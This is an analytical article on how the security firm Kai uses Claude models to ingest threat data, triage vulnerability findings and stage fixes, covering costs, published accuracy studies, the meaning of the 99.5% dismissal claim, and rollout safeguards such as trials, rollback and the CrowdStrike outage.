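Anthropic's case study lists scanner findings, logs, asset inventories and threat feeds as inputs. They come in different forms. A scanner finding is a short record with fixed fields, such as the machine's name, the CVE number and the installed version. An inventory is a table, usually with gaps. A threat report is prose written for people, and it may be dozens of pages long.

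All of it goes through the harness first. Kai built the harness from deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. The case study lists five jobs for them without explaining how Kai does each one, but they are common in data processing:

- ingesting, which means fetching data from each tool and translating it into a common format;
- cleansing, such as repairing dates that one scanner writes differently from another;
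- deduplicating, for example when two scanners report the same flaw on the same machine;
- validating, such as checking that a CVE number exists and that the machine is in the inventory;
- chunking, or splitting long documents into pieces that a model can read.

Claude then processes unstructured text and inconsistent findings. For instance, one scanner might report version 2.1 of a library on a machine while another reports version 2.3. A fixed rule could always use the newer scan, but a model can also take into account how each scanner detected the version. If the case study's wording is exact, findings that agree may never reach Claude. Claude produces structured information that Kai turns into repair plans and detection rules.

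The main reason to run fixed algorithms first is cost. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word, while ordinary code can check a record for almost nothing. Elastic, which sells search and security software, uses fixed queries in its own security operations center to close obvious false alarms before any agent reads them. Fixed code is also easier to audit, since an engineer can find the exact rule that dropped a record. And it can keep sensitive information away from the model, as Google Cloud advises.

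Preparation probably improves the model's answers too. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* (2026) concludes that a capable model guesses when given unstructured context, but reasons through the problem when given a few well-defined tools and a process for using them. That conclusion comes from an experiment with one attack scenario in one dataset.

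The drawback of fixed code is that it also repeats its mistakes. If it merges two machines that share a name, Claude will receive data that shows only one machine.

### Cloudflare's harness

Kai has not published its harness, but the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare describes one of its own in detail in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). Cloudflare's agents search the company's source code for new vulnerabilities, whereas Kai mostly starts from flaws that scanners have already reported. Several of the design problems are still the same.

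Removing duplicate findings takes judgment, because two findings can describe the same bug in different words, so a language model suits the task. But if a model compared every pair, the number of comparisons would grow with the square of the number of findings. Cloudflare had 13,841 findings in its system, which make about 96 million pairs, and 250 million findings would make about 31 quadrillion. Cloudflare therefore uses ordinary code to index the findings by file, function and rare words and to pick a short list of likely matches for each one, which an agent then reads. This removed 5,442 duplicates, or 39% of the total. The problem is probably easier for Kai, because a CVE number and a machine name are enough to identify most scanner findings.

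Another is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At Cloudflare, agents forgot bugs they had already found and began to make things up as the window filled. Cloudflare now gives each agent a job small enough to use less than a quarter of the window, and saves results in a database as they arrive. The database also lets a run, which can last 14 hours, resume after a crash.

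Cloudflare sometimes received a model provider's error message as ordinary text with a success code, so its harness could treat the failed task as finished. This kind of failure is harder to spot than a crash. In a system like Kai's, it could make a batch of findings look free of problems when no model had examined it.

Cloudflare also works hard to check its agents' findings. Code confirms that the files an agent cites exist, and a separate agent then tries to disprove the finding. Of 20,799 raw candidates, 12,057 remained. Findings from another harness brought the total to 13,841, and after removing duplicates and 1,154 misdirected or low-risk items, Cloudflare had 7,245 for its engineers to fix. It gives no recall figure because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code.

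The later checks use a different model from the search, since a second model is less likely to miss the same things. The case study mentions only Claude models at Kai. Sonnet and Opus could check each other, but they come from the same company and may make similar mistakes.

### One threat report, step by step

Suppose a security company publishes a 20-page report on a criminal group that breaks into web servers through the flaw from our earlier example, in the library that unpacks compressed files. Kai has not published how its agents link such a report to a customer's machines, but a system with the same parts as Kai's could work as follows.

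The harness downloads the report, checks that it is new, removes menus and other clutter, and splits the text into chunks. Claude reads each chunk and fills in a form with fixed fields: the group's name, the CVE number, the affected software, the attack techniques and the industries under attack. The report also mentions four flaws the group used in earlier years, and Claude has to distinguish these from the current one. Code then checks that each CVE number exists in the public catalogue and appears in the report.

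The next step is to look up which versions of the library have the flaw. According to *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026), the National Vulnerability Database records these versions using product identifiers called CPEs, while databases such as Open Source Vulnerabilities use package names and version ranges.

Code can match software to known flaws without a language model. *SMSI* (2026), a paper on automated threat modeling, gives the example of `cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:2.14.1`, the identifier for version 2.14.1 of the logging library Log4j. The *SMSI* software retrieves every catalogued flaw whose version range includes that release. If a component has no identifier, the software builds one from the product's name and version. This step is likely to cause errors because inventories often list one product under several names.

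Suppose 2,200 of the 3,000 machines with the library have an affected version, and the inventory lists an owner for 1,900 of these. An agent can look for the owners of the other 300 in deployment records, much as Cloudflare's agents identify the owners of faulty code from its wiki, tickets and configuration files. The result is a list of 2,200 machines, nearly all with an owner, each linked to the passage in the report that made it relevant. Kai's agents would still have to work out which machines are in real danger.

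Anthropic reports that Kai cut the response to new flaws and supply-chain attacks, including finding every affected asset, from days or weeks to a few minutes. That speed is believable for matching threats to assets, which is a quick database query if the inventory is already in good order. The claim that Kai finds *all* affected assets is harder to believe because it requires a complete inventory.

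### How accurately models read threat reports

The riskiest step in this example is when Claude fills in the form. Studies of other models suggest that Claude would usually find the right vulnerability but might also report several irrelevant ones.

*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) used language models to list the groups, vulnerabilities and attack techniques in 315 reports on hacking campaigns. It tested two cheap models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and a stronger one, GPT-6.1-Sol. For vulnerabilities, all three had recall of 86% to 90% but precision of only 6% to 7%. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15 CVE numbers per report, although the answer key never had more than two for any report.

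The precision figures are strict because the answer key contains only the main vulnerabilities in each campaign, so any other extracted item counts as an error. Qian also had other language models classify a sample of the extracted items. By this estimate, 66% of the errors were background mentions, such as flaws from an earlier attack, and 20% were relevant to the campaign but missing from the answer key. Only about 1% had no support in the text.

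So checking that a CVE number is real and appears in the report, as in the example, would catch very few of these errors. All four of the group's old flaws would pass, and the platform might then send urgent warnings about them to the owners of hundreds of other machines. If this happened often, the owners would learn to ignore the warnings.

One partial remedy is to ask the model the same question several times. Qian did this five times per chunk and ranked the answers by frequency. For vulnerabilities, the top 20% of the ranking contained 96% of the correct answers. But a model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. When Qian added one false sentence linking a vulnerability to the attack, the two cheap models accepted it in at least 95% of 45 tests. Checking a second, independent source would be better than asking the model about the same report again.

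*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also found low precision when it tested models on Microsoft's own threat intelligence work. Those models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, are much weaker than current ones. Still, language models find many more attack techniques than older software does. In *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026), a language-model system found 46.4% of the techniques in 105 reports, while a tool without a language model found 15.8%. Precision was about 19% for both.

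All such figures depend on what counts as a correct answer. If a model extracts that a group "uses Cobalt Strike", a hacking tool, and the answer key has "deployed Cobalt Strike Beacon", some researchers would accept the answer and others would not. Hakim and Song (2026), in *Ranked by the Matcher*, scored one fixed set of answers under several published or plausible rules. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.16 to 0.70. They could reconstruct the scoring rule for only five of the twelve systems they examined.

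### The choice of Claude

Kai chose Claude after comparing several models on typical exposure management tasks. According to Anthropic, Kai measured extraction accuracy, how often the output fit the required format, how often it contained made-up information, speed, cost, and how much cleanup a person had to do afterward. The format matters because code processes the output next. An entry such as "2.3 or later, probably" in a version number field may cause the next step to fail.

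Bolzoni said Claude stood out for its consistency across the volume and variety of customers' data. Anthropic published the case study to promote Claude, and it doesn't include scores, the names of the other models, or the number of tasks Kai used. It is reasonable evidence that Claude was good enough for Kai to build on, but it doesn't show whether Claude was better than the alternatives, or by how much. If Kai publishes an accuracy score, it will need to publish the scoring rule too.

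Kai sends some tasks to Claude Sonnet and others to Claude Opus, depending on which suits the task, but has not published how it decides. Anthropic's *Pricing* recommends Sonnet for most production work and Opus for the most complex reasoning, and the current Opus costs twice as much per token. It would make sense for Kai to use Sonnet to fill in forms from threat reports and Opus to resolve conflicting evidence about an important machine.

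Kai expects its platform to improve as models do, but changing models may take some work. Hakim and Song ran a set of fixed checks on the output of seven model setups. The checks never lowered precision for models hosted on a provider's servers, but always lowered it for models running offline. The researchers think this is probably because they wrote the checks around the habits of a strong model, so the checks rejected correct answers that other models phrased differently. Kai uses hosted models, whose precision the checks did not lower, but it would still be wise for the company to retest its harness with every new version of Claude.

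Kai uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models in Amazon's cloud. A list of a company's unpatched machines would be very useful to an attacker, so customers have strict requirements about where it goes and who can see it. Bolzoni told Anthropic that Bedrock's access controls, monitoring and compliance framework made it possible for customers to approve autonomous operation. Using Bedrock also meant one less vendor handling their data, though depending on a single model supplier has risks.

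### The cost of 250 million findings

Anthropic reports that Kai investigated 250 million findings in 20 hours, or about 3,500 a second. That is far too many for people to investigate, and having a model read them one at a time would be expensive.

Kai has not published its token use, so any cost estimate needs assumptions. If Claude takes in 1,800 tokens per finding, covering the finding and some facts about the machine, and writes a short answer of 200 tokens, it would use 2,000 tokens per finding and 500 billion in total. Anthropic's current list prices per million tokens are $2 for input and $10 for output with Sonnet 5.5, and $4 and $20 with Opus 5.5. The table also shows the case where the harness first sorts the findings into groups of 100 and Claude answers once per group.

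| | One finding at a time | Groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the model | 250 million | 2.5 million |
| Requests per second | about 3,500 | about 35 |
| Tokens | 500 billion | 5 billion |
| Cost with Sonnet 5.5 | $1.4 million | $14,000 |
| Cost with Opus 5.5 | $2.8 million | $28,000 |

Kai's actual bill was surely different, because Bedrock sets its own prices and Kai may have a discount or may have used older models. But a hundredfold reduction would affect the bill more than any of these.

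Kai has not published its grouping ratio either. A ratio of 100 machines to one group seems plausible, because large companies install the same software on thousands of machines. The 2,200 machines with the faulty library might fall into 20 groups, depending on the library's version, whether anything uses it, and whether the machine is reachable from the internet. But an error about a group affects every machine in it. If the groups are too broad, an exposed web server could be grouped with a hundred harmless laptops and get the same answer.

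The assumption of 2,000 tokens allows only a quick look at each finding or group. Jewitt reports in *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* that Elastic's agents use about 113,000 tokens to investigate one Windows alert, costing $0.69. These were specialized agents that each followed a fixed method and ran on Sonnet 4.5, an older model. A single general agent cost $3.42 per alert. In a small test on four other alerts, the general agent skipped an important step half the time, while the specialized agent never did.

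At $0.69 each, investigating 250 million findings would cost $172.5 million, and investigating 2.5 million groups would cost about $1.7 million. The comparison is rough because alerts and vulnerabilities differ, but the cost makes it very unlikely that Claude examined each finding the way an analyst would. Probably, fixed rules settled most of the findings, the groups were very large, or Claude checked each one only briefly. Any of these could be good engineering, but a customer deciding whether to trust the results would need to know which it was, because bad rules, poor grouping and brief checks would each miss different dangers.

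## Separating real dangers from false positives

After Kai's platform matches a flaw to a customer's machines, its agents decide which findings are dangerous. Kai reports that in one case it dismissed 99.5% of the findings. That rate is plausible because most findings are harmless, but it doesn't show how many real dangers Kai also dismissed.

### How to judge a finding

An analyst can stop as soon as one check rules out an attack. She first checks whether the vulnerable code is present, since the scanner may have misread a version number, and then whether it ever runs. A program may include a large library but use only a few of its functions, so the faulty one can go unused.

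If the code does run, she needs to know whether an attacker can get to it. Security staff call this reachability, which has two meanings. A flaw is reachable in the code if some chain of function calls leads to it, and reachable over the network if an attacker can send data to the machine. A remote attacker usually needs both, along with any settings that trigger the flaw.

Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) describe two programs in *SCARVA* that a scanner would flag, though only the first is in danger. Version 1.4.7 of the web server nginx came with a copy of the encryption library OpenSSL that contained Heartbleed, a flaw that lets outsiders read parts of a server's memory. Anyone who could open a secure connection to the server could trigger it. The database MongoDB 8.2.6 includes a copy of the compression library Brotli that also has a known flaw. But by default MongoDB compresses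 its network messages with other libraries, so an attacker's data never reaches the flaw.

Ordinary software can check reachability in the code by mapping which functions call which. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's OSV-Scanner on 30 cases from Go projects, with and without its reachability check. The check raised precision only from 24% to 29% and lowered recall from 100% to 86%. A map of function calls shows that a path exists, but not whether the program can ever meet the conditions for taking it.

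The analyst also has to consider chaining, in which an attacker combines flaws. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since a machine with 500 findings has about 125,000 possible pairs. One shortcut is to record what access each flaw requires and what access it gives, then look for cases where one flaw gives the access another requires.

According to Anthropic, Kai's agents score each finding by whether an attacker could reach it over the network, chain it with other flaws, and exploit it in practice. Those are sensible criteria, but Kai has not published how it weighs them or how it determines whether a piece of code ever runs.

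### Severity, probability and known exploitation

The last check is whether anyone is exploiting the flaw elsewhere. For this, companies mostly rely on public sources, which they often combine with a severity score.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10. The base score depends on traits of the flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much control they gain. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

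The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates that likelihood as the probability, between 0 and 1, that someone will exploit a flaw somewhere in the world in the next 30 days. A flaw with a low score can still carry a much higher risk over a year. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) extends the estimate to a full year by assuming that the score stays constant, which turns a monthly probability of 2% into about 22%.

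The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), the US government list that came up earlier in Verizon's and Rapid7's figures. In a July bulletin, CISA (2026) said it had added two flaws based on "evidence of active exploitation". The list had 1,814 entries in early December, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. It is far from complete. The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list with 4,599 entries, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026).

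Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested how well CVSS and EPSS identify the flaws that attackers go on to exploit. They took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025, reconstructed each one's scores as of 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5% (1,919 flaws) under each system. Over the next 180 days, 40 of the 38,368 flaws were added to the KEV list. The EPSS selection included 16 of those 40, and the CVSS selection included 5. A random selection of the same size would have included two on average.

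CVSS did badly partly because so many flaws share a score. Flaws tied at 9.8 took 1,678 of its 1,919 places, and the researchers had to choose among them by publication date. Even the luckiest choice would have included only nine of the 40. For flaws from the first quarter of 2026, CVSS found 4 out of 11 and EPSS found 3, but that is too few to conclude much. Both tests used an older version of EPSS. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the version released in June 2026 is 23% better, though the company helped create the system.

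EPSS scores also change. One flaw, CVE-2025-68613, scored 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 about three weeks later. It joined the KEV list in March 2026. A company that set the flaw aside in the first week would have needed to reassess it soon.

These weaknesses are a reason to use all three sources together. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) found that combining them takes much less work than using CVSS alone and still covers most exploited flaws. It also notes that some rules, including the payment card industry's, still set repair deadlines by CVSS, so companies can't drop it.

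### One flaw on two machines

All three sources describe a flaw without describing the machine it is on. Suppose the flaw in our compression library has a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS score of 0.6, and is on the KEV list. This public data would be the same for a company's public web server, which uses the library to unpack files from customers, and for its internal payroll server, where the library came with a backup tool that nobody has ever turned on.

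In context, the web server is an emergency and the payroll server can wait for its next routine update. Suppose the web server also has a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.5 that gives a limited account administrator rights. This flaw should rank above the payroll server's 9.8 despite its lower score, because an intruder who gets in through the compression library could use it next. The SANS Internet Storm Center likewise argues that a 6.5 that ransomware groups actively chain with other flaws should rank above a dormant 9.8.

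The answer for the payroll server is temporary. If an administrator turns on the backup tool in March, a finding that was harmless in February may become dangerous, even though the library and its scores haven't changed. A platform that dismisses findings therefore has to record why it dismissed each one and check whether the reason still holds.

The US government has moved toward this way of ranking. In June 2026, as Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, reported, CISA told federal agencies to stop setting priorities by CVSS score. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four factors that now decide how urgent a repair is:

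- whether the machine is publicly exposed;
- whether the flaw is on the KEV list;
- whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack;
- whether the attacker gains partial or total control.

CISA publishes the last three for every flaw, according to the security company Tenable, so an agency only has to work out the exposure of its own machines. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calculates that taking a machine off the public internet can give 76.7% of its flaws a longer deadline. None of the four factors covers whether the machine ever runs the faulty code, so a product like Kai's could still do better.

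### What Kai's 99.5% means

Kai's best-known result comes from one large company, where the platform went through 2.5 million SCA findings in under an hour. The findings came from 5,000 container images (packages containing an application and everything it needs to run), an average of 500 per image. Companies usually build many images from the same base, so a large share of the findings were probably near-duplicates. Kai's model supplier published the figures, which are Kai's own.

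The case study's headline and a passage near its end give 99.5% as the share of all *findings* that Kai eliminated as false positives, but its list of results gives 99.5% as the share of *false positives* eliminated. If Kai dismissed 99.5% of all 2.5 million findings, 12,500 remain. If 2 million of the findings were false positives and Kai dismissed 99.5% of those, 510,000 remain, of which 500,000 are real. Kai probably means the first, since it appears twice and is much easier to measure: it only requires counting the dismissed findings, while the second requires knowing which findings were truly false.

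On that reading, we can't tell from the figure whether Kai found the real dangers. Suppose 20,000 of the 2.5 million findings were truly dangerous. Kai kept only 12,500 findings, so it missed at least 7,500 dangerous ones, and its recall was at most 62.5%. Its accuracy, the share of all findings it judged correctly, could still be 99.7%. If only 5,000 findings were dangerous, Kai could have caught them all, but its precision would be at most 40%.

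Accuracy is a poor measure when real dangers are rare. A program that dismissed all 2.5 million findings would still be 99.2% accurate if 20,000 of them were real. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an older tool called LineVul scored 76% accuracy by calling every warning false, which gave it a recall of zero.

Nobody outside Kai and its customer knows how many of the findings were dangerous, but a study of add-on "skills" for AI agents allows a rough comparison. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found 1,555 skills that relied on a component with a known flaw, but an attacker could reach the flaw in only 47 of them, or 3%. The 1,555 skills had about 21,000 such flaws in total. If each of the 47 had just one reachable flaw, about 0.2% of the flaws would be real dangers. At that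 rate, Kai's 2.5 million findings would include roughly 5,600 real dangers. Dismissing 99.5% of the findings could therefore be right, although container images may be quite different from skills.

A customer could check for missed dangers by having analysts investigate a random sample of the findings Kai dismissed, but the sample would have to be large. If 7,500 real dangers were among the 2,487,500 dismissed findings, a sample of 1,000 would contain three on average and would have a 5% chance of containing none. At 10 to 20 findings a day, one analyst would need 50 to 100 days to investigate the sample. That effort seems reasonable before letting software dismiss millions of findings by itself.

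Kai also investigated 250 million findings in 20 hours and dismissed 83% of them as benign, which leaves 42.5 million. That is still far too many for people to review, since 8,500 analysts would need a year if each handled 20 a day. The result is useful only if Kai can group the remaining findings and fix many of them at once, for example with one upgrade that might remove thousands.

### The 3 million hours

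According to the case study, the triage saved this one company roughly 3 million engineering and security hours a year. At Bolzoni's estimate of 10 to 20 findings per analyst per day, reviewing 2.5 million findings would take 125,000 to 250,000 working days, or 1 to 2 million hours at eight hours a day. To reach Kai's figure, analysts would have to review every finding one and a half to three times a year or spend more time on each. Repeated reviews are plausible because companies often rebuild and rescan their images.

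The rate itself looks about right. Shi and colleagues' expert reviewers took roughly 30 minutes per case, or 16 cases in an eight-hour day. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that labeling 50 warnings took about 20 hours, or 20 warnings a day. Du and colleagues report that developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent were faster, taking 10 to 20 minutes per warning.

It is doubtful that three million hours were "saved". That is a year of full-time work for about 1,500 people, and it is very unlikely that the company had that many people investigating container images or would ever have hired them. Any sensible team would also have grouped the findings. If one answer settled 100 findings on average, a single pass would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours.

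Without Kai, the company would almost certainly have left most of the findings uninvestigated. Kai therefore saved only the time that staff no longer spend on triage, and it hasn't published that figure. The larger benefit is probably wider coverage, which is worth paying for if Kai's judgments are good.

### How well language models triage findings

Kai has not published its recall or precision, so the best evidence comes from tests of other systems that do similar work, including four studies from 2026.

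- Shi and colleagues, from Purdue University and Red Hat, gave agents the code of a real project and the CVE number of a flaw in one of its components, and asked whether the flaw affected the project. They used 75 cases in Python, Java and Go, of which 22 were real dangers. This is the closest test to Kai's SCA work.
- Barsch and colleagues set a similar task with 54 cases in C and C++. In 18 an attacker could exploit the flaw, in 18 the flaw was harmless, and in 18 the library had no known flaw at all.
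- Xiong and Zhang tested agents on warnings from SAST scanners, which look for mistakes in source code. They used 2,740 small Java programs written for testing, along with samples of warnings from real projects.
- Du and colleagues used 433 warnings from Tencent's own scanner, of which 105 were real. These were common programming errors and not necessarily security flaws.

| Test | System | Recall | Precision |
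|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 76% |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 73% | 89% |
| Shi and colleagues | OSV-Scanner, no language model | 77% | 27% |
| Barsch and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 39%* |
| Barsch and colleagues | Qwen 3.8, checked by four models | 80% | 72%* |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java tests | Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% | 93%* |
| Xiong and Zhang, 50 C/C++ warnings | Claude Sonnet 4 | 96%* | 96%* |
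| Du and colleagues | Claude Opus 4 with code analysis | 88% | 83% |

*Calculated from the study's published results.

Language models are clearly much better than ordinary scanners at separating real dangers from false alarms. In Shi and colleagues' test, the scanner raised nearly three false alarms for every real danger it found, while Claude raised about one for every three real dangers it found. But in most of these tests the models dismissed between an eighth and a quarter of the real dangers, and sometimes more.

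Removing more false alarms often means losing more real dangers. Xiong and Zhang found this in a sample of 50 warnings from real Java projects. An agent running GPT-5 correctly dismissed 93% of the false alarms, the best result in the group, but it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real flaws it judged. The same agent running a DeepSeek model dismissed no real flaws but cleared only 39% of the false alarms. A company that advertised only the share of false alarms removed would choose GPT-5 and leave its customers much less safe.

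Overall recall can also hide serious gaps. In the Java tests, Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1% of the flaws that let an attacker insert database commands, but 77% of the flaws involving weak encryption. Xiong and Zhang think the agent sometimes treated warnings about weak encryption as advice about good practice instead of real flaws. Kai lets its agents dismiss warnings automatically, which Xiong and Zhang recommend against.

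Models have improved since most of these tests, but a newer model doesn't guarantee a better result. Claude Opus 5.5 did worst in the table, though its cases were probably harder because C and C++ projects don't list their components in a standard way. Barsch and colleagues ran Shi and colleagues' procedure on the same cases with two open models, and it found only 32% and 41% of the real dangers.

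In nine of the 32 assessments of exploitable cases that Barsch and colleagues reviewed, the agent had looked at a newer, repaired version of the code and concluded that there was no danger. A harness like Kai's could prevent this simple failure by setting the code version in advance. Results also improved in 13 of 18 combinations when the same model or different ones criticized the agent's work and the agent then tried again. With a panel of four models, Qwen 3.8's recall rose from 57% to 80%.

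Real dangers are much rarer in Kai's task than in these tests. In Shi and colleagues' test, 29% of the cases were real, and Claude wrongly kept about 11% of the harmless ones. With 2.5 million findings, of which 20,000 were dangerous, the same error rate would produce about 280,000 false alarms. Kai kept only 12,500 findings in total, so it wrongly kept at most about 0.5% of the harmless ones, a much lower rate than that of any system in the table.

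There are two likely explanations, and both could be true. Most of Kai's findings may have been much easier to judge than the test cases, for example because the faulty component never runs, and fixed rules could settle those reliably. Or Kai may dismiss findings more aggressively than the systems in the studies, which would probably lower its recall.

Human analysts also make mistakes, so perfect recall is not a fair standard. Kai says it aims for the accuracy of a senior analyst. Two experienced programmers who separately labeled Xiong and Zhang's 50 C/C++ warnings disagreed on seven. Shi and colleagues' reviewers confirmed only 88% of each other's first answers. A fair test of Kai would give the same random sample of findings to the platform and to several analysts, and have the analysts settle their disagreements before anyone compared their answers with Kai's.

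Anthropic's *How Semgrep delivers AI-powered code security with Claude in Amazon Bedrock* reports that Semgrep, a code-scanning company that is also an Anthropic customer, labels 20% of findings as safe to ignore, and that security researchers agree with it 96% of the time. This shows that people checked Semgrep's labels, but it doesn't measure recall, the share of real dangers Semgrep catches. Semgrep's 20% is also far more cautious than Kai's 83% or 99.5%.

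### Microsoft's experience

Microsoft built a similar system, Vuln.AI, for its own network of 25,000 devices. According to the company's post of the same name, its engineers used to work out by hand which devices each new flaw affected. They spent hours on each flaw and sometimes missed critical threats.

Now an agent reads announcements from equipment makers and a public database of flaws, and compares them with each device's model and operating system. Security engineers check and approve the results before the network's operators receive a list of vulnerable devices. A second agent answers the operators' questions and suggests what to do next.

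Microsoft reports that the system cut triage time by more than half and the time needed to understand a new flaw's effects by 70%. An engineer who used to triage 20 flaws a day would now triage more than 40, still far fewer than the millions of findings an hour that Kai claims. Microsoft also claims higher accuracy but, like Kai, gives no recall or precision figures.

The difference exists mainly because people at Microsoft still approve the results, so the system can go only as fast as they read. Microsoft's system also has a narrower job. It matches flaws to devices, which comes before most of the judgments about reachability and chaining. Linda Lee, a product manager at Microsoft, attributes much of the success to collecting good data about flaws and devices. Microsoft plans to add more detailed device profiles and let the system do more by itself.

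## Fixing vulnerabilities automatically

By July 2026, Kai had released Auto Remediation, a feature for fixing vulnerabilities that its agents have confirmed are dangerous. SecurityInfoWatch reported that it handles some fixes automatically and stages the rest for a technical team, which presumably means preparing each change so that the team only has to review it and carry it out.

### Four steps in a fix

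Fixing a vulnerability involves writing a fix, approving it, deploying it to the machines that need it, and checking that it worked. A vendor can automate only the writing and still call its product automatic remediation, so it matters which steps Kai's agents perform without human help.

| Step | What Kai reportedly does | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Agents write a repair plan or a finished code change | How often the fix is right |
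| Approving | Staff handle the changes that Kai stages for them | Who approves the fixes Kai makes itself |
| Deploying | The platform can start fixes through the customer's existing security tools | Which changes, and on which machines |
| Checking | The process includes verification | What Kai checks, and how |

The evidence is clearest for Kai's ability to write fixes. According to Anthropic, Kai sends repair plans to the owner of the affected machine, and for flaws in applications it gives engineers "commit-ready fixes", meaning changes ready to be saved to the program's source code. The engineers still have to accept each fix, build a new version of the application and release it.

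Kai probably deploys some fixes itself too. At the launch, SiliconANGLE reported that the platform could start remediation without continuous human involvement. But the case study says only that Kai "triggered" automatic remediation for the exploitable findings among the 250 million it investigated. Kai has not said how many machines the fixes reached, and if it meant all 42.5 million findings left after triage, it would be surprising if the fixes had reached every machine.

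### Choosing the least invasive fix

Kai calls its fixes "least-invasive", meaning they change as little as possible. To write one, the agents have to look at the components that the faulty software depends on and those that depend on it, because an upgrade can break either.

Suppose a web application contains version 2.3.0 of our compression library, which has the flaw. The maintainers have released two safe versions, 2.4.0 and 3.0.0. By a common convention, a major update changes the first number and may break programs that use the library, while a minor update changes the second and should not. The application also contains a document converter that uses the same library and accepts any version from 2.0 up to, but not including, 3.0.

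Both updates remove the flaw, but the newest version, 3.0.0, would break the converter, so the agent should choose 2.4.0. The fix may be a one-line change in the file that lists the application's components.

Suppose the maintainers have stopped supporting the 2.x series, and only 3.0.0 is safe. The agent could look for a newer converter that accepts 3.0.0. If there is one, the agent has to upgrade both packages and also check everything that depends on the converter. If there isn't, the company could replace the converter, copy the security fix into its own version of 2.3.0 and maintain that copy, or stop accepting compressed files for a while. Each option has drawbacks that an agent can't easily weigh, so Auto Remediation should stage this change for a person to review.

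The smallest version change isn't always the safest, because 2.4.0 could contain a new flaw. The security company Aikido handles this by comparing several possible updates. Its *AutoFix Overview* explains that the software lists the flaws each update would remove and any it would introduce.

Maintainers number an update as minor to promise that it won't break existing programs, but sometimes it does. The company will find out only by running the updated program.

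### Tests, trials and rollback

The usual first safeguard is to build the application with the fix and run its automated tests. The tests can catch a converter that no longer starts, but not a failure that nobody wrote a test for.

The next step is a trial on a few machines. Cogent Security, a startup that sells a similar product, gives an example in *Remediate faster*. A Chrome update goes first to 40 devices in the IT department. If crash reports show no problems, the update goes to 175 laptops and then to the remaining 197.

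A trial this size will catch a fault that affects every machine, but it can easily miss a rarer one. If an update breaks 1% of machines at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure among 40 is about 33%. Once the next 175 have the update, the chance rises to 88%. Picking varied machines for the trial helps, because real faults often affect only one model or unusual setup.

The other machines stay open to attack during trials. But a company that waited a day after each stage would still finish within a week, far sooner than the 43-day median in Verizon's study.

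If a fix causes trouble, the company needs a way to roll it back, usually by reinstalling the old version. This also brings back the flaw, so the machine needs some other protection in the meantime. Some changes are hard to reverse, such as a database upgrade that converts stored data to a new format. In another of Cogent's examples, a database upgrade would take six to eight hours and stop other services, so the software postpones it.

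The last safeguard is to check that the flaw is gone, using something other than the agent that wrote the fix. Cogent waits for a new scan or an updated inventory before it closes a finding, and alerts a person if the flaw is still there. This works well for upgrades, where the scanner can read the new version number, but less well for other repairs. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites earlier research in which a notable share of AI-written configuration fixes passed their checks and got past the scanners without solving the problem. A stronger check is to try the attack again, in several variations.

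### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known failure of a fast automatic change happened on July 19, 2024, and did not involve AI agents. The security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Windows machines running its software. The rules referred to a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing value crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automated check had let the rules through because of a separate bug.

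CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million machines had crashed, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many of the machines kept crashing before they could download the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand, often one machine at a time.

CrowdStrike released program updates in stages but sent this kind of rule file to everyone at once, partly because new detection rules are most useful when they arrive quickly. A trial on a few dozen ordinary Windows machines would almost certainly have revealed the problem. As the outage showed, a rollback plan also has to work on a machine that is already broken. Kai's agents need these precautions too, because they act through customers' existing tools, some of which can change every laptop in a company within minutes.

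### 12,500 fixes

At Kai's scale, even a very reliable system makes many mistakes. Suppose each of the 12,500 findings that probably remained in Kai's best-known case needs a separate fix, and 99% of the fixes are good. The other 125 or so would leave the flaw in place or break something. If tests and trials caught 90% of those, 12 or 13 bad fixes would still get through.

Many container images share a base image, so one repair to the base can remove the same flaw from all of them. If each fix resolved 100 findings, Kai would need only 125 fixes, of which one or two would be bad on average. But each bad fix would affect 100 findings, so the expected number of affected findings would still be 125.

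The main benefit is that people can review 125 fixes properly. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 31 hours, while 12,500 separate fixes would take 3,125 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work.

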